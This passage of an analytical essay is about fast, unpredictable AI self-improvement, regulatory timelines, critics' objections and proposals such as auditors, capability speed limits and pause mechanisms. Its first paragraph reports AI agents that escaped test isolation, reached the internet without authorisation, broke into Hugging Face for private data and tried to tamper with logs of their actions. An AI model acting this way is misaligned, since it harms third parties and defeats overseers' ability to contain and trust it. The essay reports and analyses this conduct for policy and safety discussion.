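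But even these methods require some foresight. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 AI agents a set of cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with the transcripts of their actions. To keep the agents isolated, the designers had to anticipate every way out, and the agents found one they had missed.

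Unpredictable behaviour makes it harder to show that a system is safe, which is different from showing that it is dangerous. That difficulty can still be enough reason to withhold approval. Drug regulators, for example, can refuse to approve a new medicine without proving that it is harmful.

So far most surprises have done little damage. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models did things that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most caused no known harm outside the companies. Engineers in most industries learn about safety from minor failures like these, but they need time to study them before building something much more powerful.

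### Five years of progress between reviews

Suppose a regulator reviews the most capable AI systems every six months. If AI improves at ten times today's pace, each cycle covers 6 × 10 = 60 months of progress at today's pace, or five years' worth. Other official timetables stretch in the same way:

| Period | Progress at twice today's pace | Progress at ten times today's pace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days' notice of a committee meeting | 1 month | 5 months |
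| Six-month review cycle | 1 year | 5 years |
| Two-year term of the US Congress | 4 years | 20 years |

To examine AI after every six months' worth of progress, the regulator would have to complete a review every 18 days. The US Food and Drug Administration must announce advisory committee meetings at least 15 days ahead, and a similar notice period would take up most of the 18 days.

The delay would not be obvious at first. Suppose AI took over all AI research on the day of one review, and progress then accelerated as Chan and colleagues' figures imply, with no other bottlenecks. The next review would cover about 7 months of progress at today's pace, the second about 12 months, and the third about three years. A regulator might reasonably decide that the timetable was working after the first of these reviews.

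MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, illustrate how such a pace would affect decisions by imagining the century after 1925 compressed into ten years. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that if they had been forced to decide within twenty-four hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

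The danger of acceleration comes from things that do not speed up. If everything sped up equally, including people, the same events would happen in less time. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an equivalent to this mismatch, in which technology changes at its usual rate but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

This argument does not depend on an intelligence explosion or on faster-than-exponential growth. Ord imagines that self-improvement only makes AI progress ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the growth curve. Capabilities would probably still outpace safety research, deliberation inside companies and society's ability to understand what was happening. Each new model would be a bigger jump, so people would have less chance to learn from the ill effects of moderately powerful ones. A lag of a few months would also mean a much larger gap in capability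 between rivals, making it more likely that one developer ends up with everything.

The argument doesn't strictly need unpredictability either, since anyone who knew about Ord's tenfold speed-up could predict the whole curve. Speed and unpredictability are dangerous mainly in combination. If AI progress were fast but predictable, governments could prepare years ahead, and if it were slow but unpredictable, they could correct their mistakes as they went along.

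AI could also help people respond faster. Chan and colleagues point out that in cybersecurity, attack and defence are both largely digital work, so the two might keep pace with each other. Biology is less promising. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas somebody has to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one person at a time.

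Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI does good or harm mostly when people use it, and that use spreads slowly. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electricity did little for productivity, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers to benefit from it. In August 2024, 40% of US adults were using generative AI, but for at most 3.5% of working hours. On this view, a tenfold speed-up in the laboratory might affect the rest of the economy only slowly.

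Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that AI would transform hospitals or law firms within months. It applies less to the company that builds the AI, which can use a new system the day it is ready. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were internal to OpenAI, so no customer had to adopt them first. Slow adoption elsewhere therefore provides little protection against dangers that begin inside a developer.

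### Critics who reject the framing

Narayanan and Kapoor do not think that AI is predictable. In a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that AI's social effects in three to five years are "anyone's guess", even if its capabilities stop improving. Few people foresaw the popularity of AI companions or the delusions that flattering chatbots can encourage, and the election manipulation that many expected had not happened. They consider technical progress easier to predict than its effects on society, citing a 2021 essay in which Kokotajlo described AI's abilities in 2026 very accurately but was mostly wrong about the social consequences.

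Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's outcomes are unpredictable but deny that this is a sign of catastrophe. Cars and social media also had effects that nobody foresaw, because those effects came from millions of people finding uses for them. The two recommend building resilience, the ability to absorb shocks and recover from them, instead of trying to predict and prevent every harm. They also warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology.

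Narayanan and Kapoor's case depends on the claim that self-improvement cannot remove the main limits on AI's power, because those limits lie outside the system. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* answers that within two to ten years a self-improvement loop will produce models capable enough to make such limits irrelevant. Each side assumes what the other denies, though Narayanan and Kapoor are unusually frank about the risk, saying that if they are mistaken, they will probably be "wrong wholesale" rather than slightly wrong. Resilience works only if a society survives its first serious mistake, so it suits the world Narayanan and Kapoor expect much better than the one their opponents expect.

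In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, Mohamed El Louadi (2025) argued that nobody had observed sustained self-improvement in the sixty years since Good's paper, and that talk of superintelligence distracts from lost jobs, biased systems and the concentration of computing power in a few companies. He argued that it also helps those companies by making them look like the only ones who can be trusted with safety.

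Some of the evidence is already out of date. El Louadi wrote in November 2025 that people controlled every stage of AI development, but by August 2026 AI was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level supervision. But nobody has yet seen a self-improvement loop run without people, so part of the objection stands. The suspicion about motives is also reasonable, though a warning that serves a company's interests can still be true. The two sets of concerns also overlap, and an auditor inside an AI company could look into both. Chan and colleagues list the erosion of checks on power among the main dangers of an intelligence explosion.

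Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in self-improvement refers to. Every self-improvement loop relies on a signal, such as a test score, in place of human judgement, and Salvaggio argues that today's models cannot produce good enough signals for every part of their own development. Like Hall, Salvaggio thinks that progress needs variety, which copies of one model do not supply by themselves. Salvaggio does not deny that models have become much better at tasks with checkable answers, but sees no reason to assume that this progress carries over to everything else they would need for self-improvement.

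Asking whether AI systems really improve themselves is useful even to someone who expects rapid progress. If people still choose the tasks and the tests, much of the unpredictability comes from a company's decisions, which outsiders can ask about. But Salvaggio's evidence concerns present systems, and the case for preparing now rests on what their successors might do. If critics are right that AI systems do not yet improve themselves without people, there is more time to prepare, but preparation may still be necessary.

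### What to do without a forecast

Chan and colleagues first propose ways to gather better information. They want policymakers to consider requiring leading AI companies to report how much of their research is done by AI, how fast their systems are improving, and how they divide spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Economists need these figures to estimate the returns to research. Chan and colleagues also suggest placing independent auditors inside some companies, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at power plants. These measures would mostly reduce uncertainty about the course of the takeoff. They would not show what a particular system will do next, although reports of past incidents would give some idea.

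Chan and colleagues also propose a speed limit on the growth of capabilities, which would cap the pace of an unpredictable takeoff without requiring a forecast. Enforcing the limit would require a way to measure capabilities. For example, a limit of 15 points a year on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index would have roughly halved the company's recent progress. But a company could obey that limit while its systems improved rapidly at something the index doesn't measure.

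To guard against unpredictable actions, Chan and colleagues suggest keeping some automated research on networks with no outside connection, and giving governments and data centre operators ways to pause particular research jobs. Pausing a system doesn't require predicting what it will do, but someone has to notice the problem in time. If research were moving ten times faster than normal and governments took six months to agree on a pause, five years' worth of normal progress would happen before the pause began, so they would have to agree beforehand on what would trigger one. Chan and colleagues also warn that a government could abuse these powers by slowing every company except the one it favours.

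RAND's strategy starts from a list of things that policymakers do not know. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises five of them:

- how close AI is to being too dangerous to be worth its benefits
- whether humans and advanced AI can coexist stably
- whether countries can cooperate to restrain development
- whether one country could gain a decisive lead
- whether anyone could suppress a rival's AI programme

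Different answers favour very different policies, from racing for dominance to a verified global moratorium or, as a last resort, hardened settlements where some people might survive. RAND therefore recommends that the United States keep its options open, an approach it calls Freedom of Action. This means funding now what several policies would need, such as ways to verify agreements and plans for responding to crises. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also written for RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) similarly seek to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

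Governments can respond to unpredictable outcomes, and to uncertainty about what rival governments will do, by keeping their options open. This works best when waiting does little harm. But some options conflict. A country that builds up a lead in case it needs to dominate may frighten its rivals into refusing a moratorium, which it also wanted to keep as an option. Options can also expire. In a fast takeoff, a government that is still waiting for more certainty may end up with a policy by default.

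MacAskill and Moorhouse expect an intelligence explosion to raise problems including new weapons, seizures of power by whoever controls the AI, and the legal rights of digital minds. Superintelligent advisers might help with some of these, but others will arise before such advisers exist. They therefore propose starting now on measures such as spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries, building AI tools that help groups make decisions, and removing rules that would stop governments from using advanced AI.

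Like RAND's strategy, these measures address unpredictable outcomes, and in one respect they make use of the unpredictability. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists the "veil of ignorance" among the opportunities that close early. This is the philosopher John Rawls's idea that people choose fairer rules when they don't know their own place in the result. Companies and countries may agree to share power while none of them knows who will win, but the eventual winner would have much less reason to agree. The plan's weakness is that people can prepare in detail only for problems they have thought of. Better decision-making tools are probably the safest choice, because they would also help with unforeseen problems.

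Others would rather not build such systems, or at least not yet. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, says in Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) that fully autonomous self-improvement is probably "the worst idea in the history of humanity". In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland and others, humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. The scenario also includes "mutually assured compute destruction", a deterrent modelled on nuclear deterrence but aimed at computing power.

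Refusal is the most direct answer to a system whose actions nobody can predict, because the system is never built. But refusal gives up the benefits, and the future then depends on whether every government and company keeps to the agreement, which is also hard to predict. It also requires a definition of what to refuse. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press in the same article that a kind of recursive self-improvement has been going on for years, since developers use each generation of models to write code for the next. Aguirre objects to full autonomy, and a ban on that would still allow this practice. It would also allow a company to hand over 99% of the work, and the people doing the last 1% might no longer understand what they were approving.
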